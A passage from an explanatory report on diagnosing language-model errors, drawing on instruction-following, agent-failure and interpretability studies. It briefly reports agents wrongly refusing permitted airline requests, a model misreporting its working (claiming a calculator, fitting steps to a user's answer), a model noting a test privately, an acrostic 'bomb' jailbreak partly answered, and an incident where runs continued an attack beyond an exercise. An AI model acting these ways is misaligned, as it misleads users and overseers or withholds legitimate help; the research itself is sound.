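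An omission may also have a cause other than a lapse. When the list had 500 words, OpenAI's o3 wrote reports of only about 1,500 tokens, so every third word would have had to come from the list. It may have omitted words because it kept the report short, not because it lost track of them. Likewise, a model that writes "strategic" instead of "strategy" may have thought this satisfied the instruction, which would be a mistake rather than a slip. The investigator can ask it separately whether "strategic" counts as the exact word "strategy". If it says no, a slip becomes more likely.

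The position of a missed word is another clue. In lists of moderate length, models missed words near the end more often than those near the beginning. On a list of 100 words, GPT-4.1-mini's error rate was 3.4 times as high in the last third as in the first. The effect was strongest at around 150 to 200 words and faded in longer lists, as models began to miss words throughout. Putting the most important instructions first may therefore help with a moderately long list, but less with a very long one.

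### Newer models and harder instructions

These limits have since risen a lot. In May 2026 Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test and described the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. The newer models included all 500 words, so Arize extended the list into the thousands. GPT-5.5 still included about 99% of the words when the list reached 5,000, though its score dipped at 4,000.

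The failures had changed too. DeepSeek V4 Pro still dropped words, starting at about 750. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on thinking and wrote little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped and explained that it couldn't fit so many terms into a coherent report. A safety filter blocked many of the requests to Claude Opus 4.7, apparently because long random lists contained combinations of words such as "anthrax" and "cyanide". The last three failures aren't lapses, but a script that only counts missing words would record them all as omissions.

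Current models cannot follow thousands of instructions of every kind. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between one and 12 rules at a time and checked their answers with fixed programs. The rules included avoiding a letter, writing an exact number of paragraphs and making each sentence longer than the last. GPT-5.5, the best model, followed every rule in fewer than half of its answers once there were seven rules. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three rules or fewer.

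A model can satisfy a keyword rule by using the word once, but an exact sentence count depends on everything it writes. Vasileva found that each added rule reduced compliance with rules about structure twice as much as compliance with rules about words. Models often came close, for example by writing 48 words instead of the required 50, so they seem to have understood the rule but not kept to it.

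Even so, many of these failures are not errors of execution. Vasileva fits the average pass rate for each rule, when a model has k rules to follow, with the formula

pass rate = 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

Models fail 28% of the time with one rule, and the formula gives a pass rate of about 41% with eight, which is a 59% failure rate. Nearly half of the failures at eight rules would be expected even if each rule were given alone, and some of those probably reflect a missing skill. The other 31 percentage points appear only when the model has several rules to follow at once, so they are better candidates for slips and lapses. To tell which kind a particular failure is, one can test the model on the broken rule alone.

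Vasileva argues that failures on different rules are nearly independent, so the chances of following each one multiply. The averages across all models don't fit this claim. If a model had an independent 41% chance of following each rule, it would follow all eight in only 0.08% of cases, but the observed figure was 5.7%. Averaging strong models with weak ones explains at least part of the gap. The weak correlations within each model are better evidence for the claim than these averages.

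Some combinations of instructions are impossible to satisfy. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), which tests lists of up to 20 instructions, separates pairs that no text could satisfy from pairs that a model tends not to satisfy together. An impossible pair is a fault in the input, so retrying or retraining the model won't fix it.

### An operation that fails only in a crowded context

In longer tasks, the investigator first has to find the step that failed. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) does this for 142 failed runs by agents that handled airline bookings, shop orders, files, customer records and medical records. It divides each task into small steps and labels the first one that went wrong, because an early error can spoil every step after it.

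In one run, an agent collected the right handling times for a set of customer service cases but calculated the wrong average. When the researchers gave the model only the list of times, it consistently calculated the correct average. Similarly, the model could apply airline rules correctly when it saw them in isolation. Song and colleagues attribute the failures to distraction by other material in the context, such as instructions and earlier tool results.

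Running the failed step alone is the most direct test for an execution error, but a correct answer can mislead. When the researchers gave the model a short list of times, they also selected the relevant numbers for it. The model may originally have failed to find those numbers in the full context, rather than to average them correctly. An intermediate test is to keep the whole context and repeat the list at the end. If the model now gets the average right, the problem was probably finding the numbers. If it still fails, the surrounding text is more likely to be interfering with the calculation.

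Some of the airline agents changed bookings they weren't allowed to change, and others told customers that a permitted upgrade was forbidden. A log of forbidden actions would miss the second kind of error, because in those cases the agent took no action.

### Can an error in one direction be a slip?

The poker agents in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* almost always erred by being too cautious. In 218 of its interpretable errors, Haiku misapplied a rule that it had just restated correctly. In 99.5% of these, it folded, checked or called when the rule required a raise. Most of these decisions were not close. On average, its estimated chance of winning was 0.19 above the threshold for raising.

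Human slips often go in one direction. Norman ended up at home instead of the fish store because he followed his familiar route out of habit, and the same habit would never have taken him to the fish store by accident. A one-sided pattern of errors is therefore evidence against random noise, but it doesn't rule out a slip.

The agents' explanations are better evidence against an error of execution. Haiku gave a reason for not raising and announced its decision, and its action differed from that decision in only 0.7% of cases. This suggests a mistake in Reason's sense. It may instead be a violation, because the agent had the rule in view and set it aside.

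When the prompt told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and to raise even with a weak-looking hand, misapplications fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. About half of the errors may therefore have come from misreading the rule as advice that a good player could overrule. The remaining errors occurred despite the explicit instruction, and 96.4% of them were still cautious. They look more like a habit that overrides the instruction, though the experiment can't confirm this.

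The 99.5% figure is also weaker evidence of a cautious habit than it seems, because any error is on the cautious side when the rule requires a raise. If nobody has bet, the pot odds are zero, and the rule requires a raise whenever the chance of winning is above 0.05. To interpret the figure, we would need to know how often the rule required a raise. The large margins and the effect of the added instruction are stronger evidence. The other model in this test, DeepSeek-Reasoner, rarely misapplied the rule, so the habit is not common to all models.

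The study also shows that an investigator can easily find slips that never happened. When a program took each agent's decision from phrases in its reasoning, Haiku appeared to act against its decision 26.4% of the time. The reasoning often mentioned several possible moves, and the program picked the wrong one. The 0.7% figure comes from having the agent state its decision on a separate line.

### Random and systematic errors

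Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is random. They ran the same question at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. The paper defines error-incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same error and approaches 1 as the errors become entirely inconsistent.

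On a four-option multiple-choice question where A is right, error can be scored by squared distance, one of the measures they used. If a model picks B in all ten runs, its error is 2, all of it from bias. If it picks A seven times and each other option once, its average answer is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Bias² is then 0.3² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.12, the variance is 0.48, and the error-incoherence is 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.8.

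Hägele and colleagues tested Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The random share of the models' errors grew as they reasoned or acted for longer. This pattern held when the team compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so the fact that difficult questions take longer doesn't fully explain it. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

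This can be consistent with the benefits of thinking in the running-total task. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger allowance for thinking, accuracy improved and the random share of the errors fell slightly in all but one of the models. An unusually long attempt may be a sign that the model has run into trouble, in which case cutting its thinking short wouldn't help.

Whether an error is random or systematic doesn't determine whether it is a slip or a mistake. A model that lacks a fact may guess differently each time, which is random error without a slip. The running totals show that slips can also be systematic. Sinha and colleagues found the same decline at a temperature of 0, and taking a majority vote over several samples at each turn helped only a little. Much of that error must therefore recur when the model repeats the same turn, even though the model can do each operation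 on its own.

The measure is more useful for choosing a remedy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to their number but left the bias unchanged. Repeating the task and comparing the results should therefore help when an error is mostly random, but if it is mostly systematic, the extra runs will give the same wrong answer.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their tests had clear right answers, and they warn that systematic error could dominate if training goals are badly specified. In the UK AISI incident, only a minority of the original runs went beyond the exercise. Yet when investigators restarted the worst run from a late point without a direct ban, every replay continued the attack. A failure can therefore look random or systematic depending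 on where the investigator restarts the run.

### Making a known step more reliable

More facts would not have helped in most of these cases. The remedies change the model's working conditions or catch the error afterwards.

Thinking is the easiest to try and has the strongest support for tasks in which the model has to keep track of something. But it takes time. In the keyword test, o3 took 26 seconds with 10 words and 220 seconds with 250. It also doesn't help with everything. Vasileva found that having models plan before writing made no difference to how many rules they could follow at once.

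A clean context addresses both distraction and self-conditioning. When Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns, models went much longer before failing. This works for a running total because the model needs only the last total from earlier turns. In a hospital task, removing old text could also remove an instruction that still applies and cause a lapse. It is safer to start a new conversation with the full instructions and a checked record of the results so far. Any wrong total in the record will carry over into the new conversation.

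Shorter steps are a common recommendation. *AGENTIF* (2025) tests models on instructions written for agents, which average 1,723 words and about 12 requirements. It finds that models rarely follow very long instructions perfectly, and suggests dividing such tasks into parts with shorter instructions. The best size for each part depends on the model. With the same total number of additions, Qwen3-32B did worse when they were split into many small turns, while Gemma 3 12B did worst with medium-sized turns.

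Dividing a task is much more effective if something checks each part. At 99% accuracy per step, a model completes 70 steps without a mistake 49% of the time. Dividing the work into seven parts of ten steps doesn't change this if accuracy stays the same. But each part succeeds 90.4% of the time, or 99.1% if a reliable check allows one retry after a failure. With these checks, the whole task succeeds about 94% of the time (0.991⁷). This assumes that the retry has the same chance of success as the first attempt, which is less likely if the failed attempt stays in the context.

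Models are often poor checkers of their own work. When Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their earlier totals, the Gemma models improved at first but then ran out of context sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. In Vasileva's tests, self-correction and choosing the best of five attempts let models handle only one or two more rules.

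Ordinary software does better than a language model at anything it can calculate exactly. Song and colleagues changed their agents' tools but not the models. The shopping tools returned products already sorted by price. The booking tool rejected changes that broke the airline's rules. It also showed which bookings the customer was allowed to change, so that the agent would not wrongly refuse a request.

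Success rates rose by an average of 7% on tasks the team had not used to design these changes, and by 11.8% on tasks it had used. With GPT-4.1, errors in processing tool results fell from five to one in the 30 shop tasks and from five to two in the 30 airline tasks. Violations of the airline's rules stayed at three, so the checks did not work equally well for every kind of error. Some agents also got further than before and then failed to follow the user's instructions, an error that the earlier failures had hidden.

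The remedy for an overridden rule is similar. Telling the poker agent to apply the rule mechanically removed about half of the misapplications. A developer could go further and have the model estimate only the chance of winning, while a program applies the rule. This would not fix bad estimates, which were the largest group of errors for both models.

A short program could compare every dose in the doctor's summary with the doses in the letter. It would flag the 5 milligrams whether the model had misread the figure or miscopied it. Checking every dose in the letter against the summary would find any dose that the summary had left out.

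## Looking inside the model for separate causes

The tests for slips, confabulations and false beliefs all start from what a model writes. But how similar two failures look may not show whether they have the same cause inside the model. Researchers with access to a model's parameters can investigate the causes directly by recording the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, changing some of them and running the model again.

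A model processes text through layers containing many thousands of units called neurons. Their raw activity is hard to interpret because a single neuron typically responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often train a second program to redescribe this activity using a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something people can name, such as a sport or an apology. Researchers choose these names after looking at the texts that activate each feature, so a label such as "unfamiliar name" is an interpretation.

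### From correlation to cause

Suppose a feature is active whenever a model invents a citation. The feature might be active for any question about citations, so this correlation doesn't show that it causes the invention.

An intervention gives better evidence. Researchers raise or lower the feature and see whether the answer changes. A common method is to add a multiple of the feature's direction d to the model's activity x at some layer:

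new x = x + αd

The number α sets the strength of the push. A very strong push in any direction can disrupt a model, so a careful experiment also tries random directions at the same strength. Even then, a successful push shows only that the feature can change the answer, not that it caused the failure being studied.

A full causal account would trace the path from the question to the answer and correctly predict the effect of changing any step by a realistic amount. One of the most detailed attempts concerns whether a model declines a question or makes up an answer, which is central to confabulation.

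### Declining by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They described the model's activity using 30 million features and drew graphs of how these features raise or lower one another's activity on a given prompt. They treated the graphs as hypotheses and tested them by changing the features in the original model.

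One of their questions was which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name the model doesn't recognise. When the model only had to continue the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked it as a question, the model apologised and said that it could find no definite record of him. The graphs suggest these steps:

1. The format of a conversation with a user activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is about. The model therefore declines by default.
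2. The parts of the name activate "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. Meanwhile, the mention of a sport activates features that push the model towards naming one. For Batkin, this push is weaker than the push towards declining.
4. If the question is about Michael Jordan instead, features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

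The results of the interventions were mostly consistent with this account. When the researchers raised the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they lowered those features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

Lindsey and colleagues then looked at an error that the model made without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study, it answered that it couldn't confidently name one. Several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers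 suppressed these features strongly enough, the model also declined to name a paper by Karpathy.

The model probably recognised Karpathy's name, which switched off its default of not answering, but could not produce one of his papers. It then gave a plausible answer from the right field. This supports separating the missing fact from the invented answer. The error also resembles a rule-based mistake, because answering when a name is familiar usually works.

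The pharmacist's invented citation could have the same cause, if the model recognises the old drug but can't name whoever first described the side effect. The pharmacist can test this without access to the model's activity by asking the same question about a made-up drug. If the model declines to answer but keeps inventing authors when asked about the real drug, the drug's familiar name is a plausible trigger for the invention.

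The account is incomplete, however. Raising the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the changes that did work were large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the examples they published are successes. Their work shows that such a mechanism exists in one model, but not how many of the model's invented answers it causes.

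### One visible failure, several processes

The same graphs can separate responses that look alike to a reader because they all seem to show working. When the model had to find the square root of 0.64, its activity showed that it computed the square root of 64. It couldn't directly compute the cosine of 23423, and apparently guessed. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it didn't have one. In a third case, a user had suggested an answer to a cosine problem, and the model fitted its steps to that answer.

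In another example, the prompt hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of a phrase and asked how to make one. The model spelled out the word, started to explain and stopped after one sentence. Someone who read only the answer might record a violation because the model appeared to identify the request and comply anyway.

The graph suggests instead that the model assembled the word piece by piece without representing its meaning. Even after writing the word, the model did not connect it with the request for instructions. When the researchers activated a "make a bomb" feature at that point, the model could refuse immediately. Once it had begun explaining, it did represent the topic, but its tendency to finish a grammatical sentence delayed the refusal. The failure thus began as a misunderstanding and continued more like one of Norman's capture errors, so a single label for the whole answer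 would leave out one of the causes.

### Familiar names in Gemma 2

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found signals of familiarity in Gemma 2, an open model from Google. They asked it about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Then they scored each feature by how well it picked out unknown names:

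s = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

A feature that is active for 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. The best features worked for all four kinds of names. One was active for "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", and another for "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men".

When the researchers raised the "unknown" feature in the 2-billion-parameter version, the model declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. When they changed its parameters so that it could no longer produce this feature, it declined far fewer. Raising the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The increases were about twice as large as the model's own activity at that point. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

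The "unknown" feature also affected recall. Some components of the model retrieve facts by attending to the name in the question, and raising the feature made them attend to it less, even for familiar names. A false signal of unfamiliarity could therefore make a model both decline to answer and fail to recall the answer. The behavioural tests would record the abstention and the recall failure separately, even though they had the same cause.

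Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base version of Gemma 2, before post-training, and the same features affected refusals in the post-trained model. Post-training seems to have given an existing signal a new use. If so, another developer's post-training might use it differently or not at all.

### Answering by default in Qwen3

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, reports what looks like the opposite default in Qwen3-1.7B, a very small open model. The test had 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts and events after the model's training data ended. The model gave 402 wrong answers and declined 147 questions. All 147 were about the later events, and nearly every question of that type names a year. Of the 153 questions about obscure facts, it got 102 wrong and declined none. A recent date, rather than a missing fact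 alone, seems to trigger the model's refusals.

Kazei also searched a set of 32,768 features for signs of refusal and confabulation. One feature was active in every refusal. Raising it made a typical opening word of a refusal the most likely first token for all 30 wrongly answered questions in the test. No comparable feature marked the wrong answers, and the features most associated with them concerned the topic and phrasing of the question. Kazei concludes that this model confabulates when its ordinary answering process runs without the necessary fact. If so, there may be no separate confabulation process to switch off.

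The search covered only one set of features at one point in the model, and those features captured only about half of the variation in its activity there. A marker for confabulation could still exist elsewhere.

Pushing a model away from refusal helps show whether it knew the answers to questions it declined. When Kazei did this on 30 declined questions, the model answered 77% of them incorrectly. When the same push was applied to 30 questions the model had answered correctly, 93% of the answers stayed correct. The model had usually declined questions it couldn't answer, so making it answer produced confabulations and revealed almost no hidden knowledge.

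The difference between the models may come from post-training. Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the questions about later events that it failed to answer correctly, which is closer to Claude 3.5 Haiku's default. The Batkin question also fits this explanation, because Haiku guessed when continuing a sentence but declined when talking to a user.

This is weaker evidence than a traced circuit. Kazei worked alone, on models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and inferred the default from the pattern of refusals and the search for features. Qwen3-1.7B also graded its own answers. An automated check done afterward on the 400 questions about later events flagged 22 for wrong reference answers or false premises and 43 as ambiguous.

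Different models may decline to answer for different reasons. An investigator can easily ask a model about invented names, obscure facts and recent events, and compare how often it declines each kind of question. If it declines only questions about recent events, its refusals are a poor guide to which facts it lacks.

### When a probe reads the question

A probe can predict errors without detecting anything about what the model knows. Questions about obscure prizes are harder than questions about capital cities, and a probe may learn to recognise the type of question. To check for this, Kazei trained simple classifiers that never saw the model's activity. They used the words of the question, features such as its length and any year it mentioned, its subject area and, in one version, the benchmark's difficulty category. The useful figure is the difference:

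gain = accuracy of the probe − accuracy of the best classifier without access to the model

The table gives the results for Qwen3-1.7B. The second column shows the accuracy of always choosing the more common outcome.

| What the probe predicts | Always the common outcome | Best classifier without the model | Probe | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is right, all questions | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
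| Whether the answer is right, obscure facts only | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, later events only | 62.6% | 77.4% | 87.0% | +9.6 |

Kazei reports a probe that predicts with 82.4% accuracy whether the model is right, but a classifier without access to the model gets 80%. The difference is too small to rely on as evidence that the probe has found the model's own sense of whether it is right, because the probe's score is the best from 29 layers, while the classifier's is the best of only four classifiers.

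With Qwen as the grader, the gains are larger for refusals than for correctness. A second AI grader, which could search the web, was stricter. With its labels, the probe's lead over a classifier using only the question's words fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points for refusals but rose from 6.0 to 9.8 for correctness. Because the order depends on the grader, we can't tell from this experiment which signal is stronger.

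Other models gave different results. On a separate set of factual questions, a probe of Llama 3.2 3B predicted correctness 24.9 points better than the best classifier without access to the model, while the gain for Qwen3-1.7B was 4.4 points. Size doesn't explain the difference, because the gain for the larger Qwen3-4B was only 5.8 points. When Kazei applied the probes to new sets of questions, the Llama probe kept about 81% of its lead over always guessing the most common outcome, while the Qwen and Gemma probes lost all of theirs.

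Testing a probe on new material is a second useful check. The performance of the probe that predicted instruction failures fell to near chance on unfamiliar types of instruction. An investigator who trains a probe on questions from one hospital department should test it on questions from another before concluding that it detects confabulation.

### A readable signal that the model doesn't use

A probe may detect something in the model's state that has no effect on the answer. Kazei trained two probes that distinguished refusals from wrong answers with accuracies of 89.4% and 88.9%. One used the model's activity just before a rescaling step and the other used the activity just after it, and their directions differed. Pushing along one direction changed the first word to a typical opening of a refusal in 92% of cases, while an equally strong push along the other did so in only 41%. Another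 feature, associated with words such as "Sorry", was active in 97% of refusals, but increasing its activity produced no apologies.

The effective direction also controlled less than it first appeared to. A push about as strong as the model's own activity made 97% of wrong answers open like a refusal, with words such as "As of", but only 30% became refusals, and in the rest the model went on to answer anyway. Kazei got about the same rate by forcing the answer to start with those words, without changing the model's activity. The push therefore seems to act mainly through the first word, and it doesn't show why the model would have declined.

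The classifiers that distinguished ignorance from errors on known facts have a similar limit. Their partial success shows that a model's activity contains some information about the kind of error, but not that this activity causes the error.

### A possible shared cause

Some researchers think that several types of error come from the same tendency. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons associated with hallucination in six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They asked each trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without declining. Then they measured each neuron's share in its layer's output while the model wrote the key words of its answer:

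contribution = size of the neuron's own output / size of the layer's total output

Classifiers that used fewer than one in a thousand of a model's neurons identified wrong answers to trivia questions with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers that used randomly chosen neurons. They also worked on biomedical questions and, in most of the models, on questions about things that don't exist. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on questions about things that don't exist was 43%, which is worse than guessing.

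Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activity of these "H-Neurons" by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, the models generally became more likely to do four things:

- accept a false premise, such as a question about the feathers of cats
- follow misleading information in the prompt
- give up a correct answer when the user doubted it
- comply with harmful requests

The researchers call the common tendency over-compliance, meaning that a model puts satisfying a request ahead of truth or safety. The effect was not always steady. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, agreement with users' incorrect feedback rose and then fell.

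If the result holds, it weakens the idea that each type of error has its own cause. Models would invent citations, abandon correct beliefs under pressure and break safety rules partly because they tend to give users what they ask for. Training a model to resist that tendency might reduce all three errors.

But one of the four behaviours is often desirable. A nurse who pastes a reliable source into the prompt wants the model to follow it, even if it contradicts what the model learned in training. The test for misleading information measures how often a model follows the supplied text, so weakening these neurons could make a model less faithful to a correct document. Gao and colleagues say that simply suppressing the neurons isn't an adequate remedy, because a model also has to remain helpful.

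The name "over-compliance" may also be too strong. The neurons also predicted wrong answers in the models before post-training, when they had not yet learned to satisfy a user. The neurons may therefore reflect something more basic, such as a tendency to produce a likely continuation when the model has little to base it on.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the claim on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of the same model, and confirmed that a few neurons can predict wrong answers. Classifiers using four to nine of Gemma 3 4B's about 348,000 neurons scored a wrong answer higher than a right one in 97% of pairs on biomedical questions, 81% on trivia and 63% on questions from web searches.

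The evidence that these neurons cause the errors was much weaker. Switching them off lowered the share of right answers to trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%. Cavus and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a causal role because the difference is statistically significant. But switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered the share to 48.2%, so only about one percentage point of the drop is specific to the selected neurons.

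It is also odd that accuracy fell, because switching off neurons that cause false answers shouldn't make a model less accurate. The researchers counted refusals as wrong answers, so more frequent refusals could explain the drop. Switching off the neurons may also have damaged the model's general abilities, which the researchers didn't test. They didn't repeat the experiments on compliance either, so the most interesting part of the original claim still rests on one study.

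They also did not find a unique set of hallucination neurons. The classifier selected 22 neurons across three sets of questions, and 19 of them were strongly correlated with neurons it had left out. Training on a different sample of the same questions often changed which neurons were selected, and no neuron was selected for all three sets. The signal is probably spread over many neurons, and the classifier picks a few representatives.

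Neither study can show whether confabulations and false beliefs have separate causes, because both put all consistently wrong answers in one group. A better test would sort the failures by behaviour first and then train a probe on confabulations alone. If the probe also detected false beliefs, and one intervention reduced both, a shared cause would be more likely. If researchers could reduce each without affecting the other, this would support separate causes. Slips and lapses would need their own tests, since all these experiments used short factual questions.

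### What internal methods can do now

Two large research groups have moved away from trying to explain models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how their Google DeepMind team shifted during the preceding year from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical safety problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

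One reason for Anthropic's change is that a model's written thinking may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another reason is that incident investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. In the replays of the UK AISI incident, for example, the written reasoning often left this unclear.

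Tools that translate a model's activity into text could help in such cases. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe a piece of internal activity in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from that description. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, they used the method to find cases where the model treated a situation as a test without writing that it was one. The training rewards only accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

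Lindsey writes that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools of this kind, but that the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) takes a similar view of AI monitoring in general, describing many techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

Looking for separate causes inside a model requires access to its internal activity. A hospital that uses a commercial model through its website can't see this activity, so it has to rely on behavioural tests. A hospital that runs an open model can train a probe on failures it has already sorted, then use the probe to decide which new answers a person should check first. The probe is worth keeping if it does this better than a classifier that reads only the questions. It can be useful for this without detecting the cause of an error, but choosing a remedy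 still requires evidence from behaviour or from an intervention.

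## Labelling a batch of failures and choosing remedies

Suppose the hospital's staff check a model's answers for a month and find 200 wrong ones. Diagnosing them one at a time shows how to repair each answer. But the hospital needs to know how many failures belong to each type before it can choose between buying a search tool, rewriting the instructions and switching models. The counts are useful only if two people would usually give a failure the same label, and if the labels identify causes that a remedy can change.

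### Letting a model do the sorting

Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, have a language model do most of this work. Their method, ErrorMap, has five steps:

1. A judge model receives the question, the wrong answer, a reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models.
2. It lists what a correct answer needs and notes whether the wrong answer contains each item, quoting the answer as evidence.
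3. It picks the first major error, summarises it and gives it a short label in its own words.
4. A model groups these labels into categories, revising the categories as it works through batches of labels.
5. A model assigns each label to one category. Repeating steps 4 and 5 inside a category gives finer ones.

The team applied this to 83 models and 35 datasets, sampling about a tenth of the failures, or roughly 7,000. The resulting taxonomy, ErrorAtlas, has 17 categories. The largest is "missing required element", which accounts for 15.6% of failures and appeared in 82 of the 83 models. Misreading the task is second, with 11.5%. Factual errors, the category closest to what most people call hallucination, make up only 5.7%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues think researchers have studied omissions and misreadings too little, given how common they are.

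The ranking depends heavily on the choice of tests. In three difficult tests of knowledge and reasoning, logical errors made up 35% of failures, compared with 9% overall, and omissions made up 8%. Many of the other tests involve writing clinical notes, formatted text or calls to software tools, which probably have more required parts to leave out. A hospital's own ranking will therefore probably differ.

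### Symptoms with the names of causes

The judge is prompted to describe the weakness in the model's thinking as well as the visible fault. But the judge sees only text, and two published examples of omissions show that text can reveal little about a fault's cause.

In one failure, the question was "what does tasmar contain". Tasmar is a drug for Parkinson's disease, and the reference answer lists its active ingredient, tolcapone, and 13 inactive ones. GPT-4o named tolcapone and then described what the drug does. It may have read the question as being about the active ingredient only, either by mistake or because the question was vague, and a clearer question would fix that. It may not have stored the inactive ingredients, in which case providing a source would fix the failure. Or it may have stored them and left them out, in which case a reminder to include them would fix it.

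In the other case, a model had to find all positive whole-number solutions to a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001. It wrote down all three orderings of 10, 10 and 1, then gave only one as its final answer. The missing items were already in its context, so a lapse is a much better guess here. The label "Missing required element" covers both cases because, like Hollnagel's "omission", it describes what an observer sees.

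The judge can also misreport a model's answer. In a third example, DeepSeek-V3 had to say which Soviet decision best matched a speech by Stalin. The model discussed the correct choice, the Warsaw Pact, and rejected it, but the judge reported that the model never mentioned it. Such an error could change the label, because overlooking an option resembles a lapse, while rejecting it for a bad reason is a mistake.

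A better record labels symptoms and causes separately. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) did this for 385 faults in software for building agents, and also labelled the type of each fault. They could see how developers had repaired the software, which is good evidence about a cause, but they still warn that the statistical links they found between symptoms and root causes don't establish causality.

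For a wrong answer, the nearest thing to a repair record is a rerun in which a single change removes the error. The hospital's record could look like this:

| What a reader sees | What the tests found | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| The dose is ten times too high | The letter had the right figure, and a second run copied it correctly | Slip |
| The cited article doesn't exist | The author changes on each attempt | Confabulation; encoding or recall failure still unclear |
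| The model approves Augmentin despite a penicillin allergy | It gives the same answer in all wordings and uses the claim in a treatment plan | Probably a false belief; standing instructions not yet checked |

ErrorMap's categories could fill the first column cheaply and help staff choose which cases to test.

### Would someone else give the same label?

People with different expertise see different errors. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) describes an answer about how engineers had tested a microphone array. A model developer noted that the answer lacked crucial information, and a scientist who knew the work also saw that it had the order of the tests wrong. A pharmacist should therefore label errors about drugs, even if someone else tests the model.

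Researchers often measure agreement between labellers with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two collections of agent runs show what to expect. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) present MAST, a list of 14 ways in which systems of cooperating agents fail, including disobeying the task, failing to ask for clarification and stopping too early. For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had four software experts go through 148 runs step by step and mark every error, which came to 841 in total.

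| Scheme | What a label describes | Check on the labels | Automatic labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ErrorAtlas | The first major error in an answer | With the judge's prompt reworded, 25 of 100 cases got a different error | A second model accepted 91% of the judge's diagnoses |
| MAST | Whether each of 14 failures occurs in a run | κ = 0.88 between experts, after three rounds of refinement | 94% agreement with experts, κ = 0.77 |
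| TRAIL | The kind of error and the step where it happened | Reviewers changed 5–6% of the steps they checked | The best 2025 model got both right for 18% of errors in research tasks and 5% in programming tasks |

Several of these figures make the labels look more reliable than they are. MAST's 94% agreement and kappa of 0.77 together imply that chance agreement was about 74%, probably because most of the 14 failures are absent from most runs. A labeller that nearly always answered "absent" would therefore look accurate. Without worked examples in its prompt, the automatic labeller's kappa was only 0.58.

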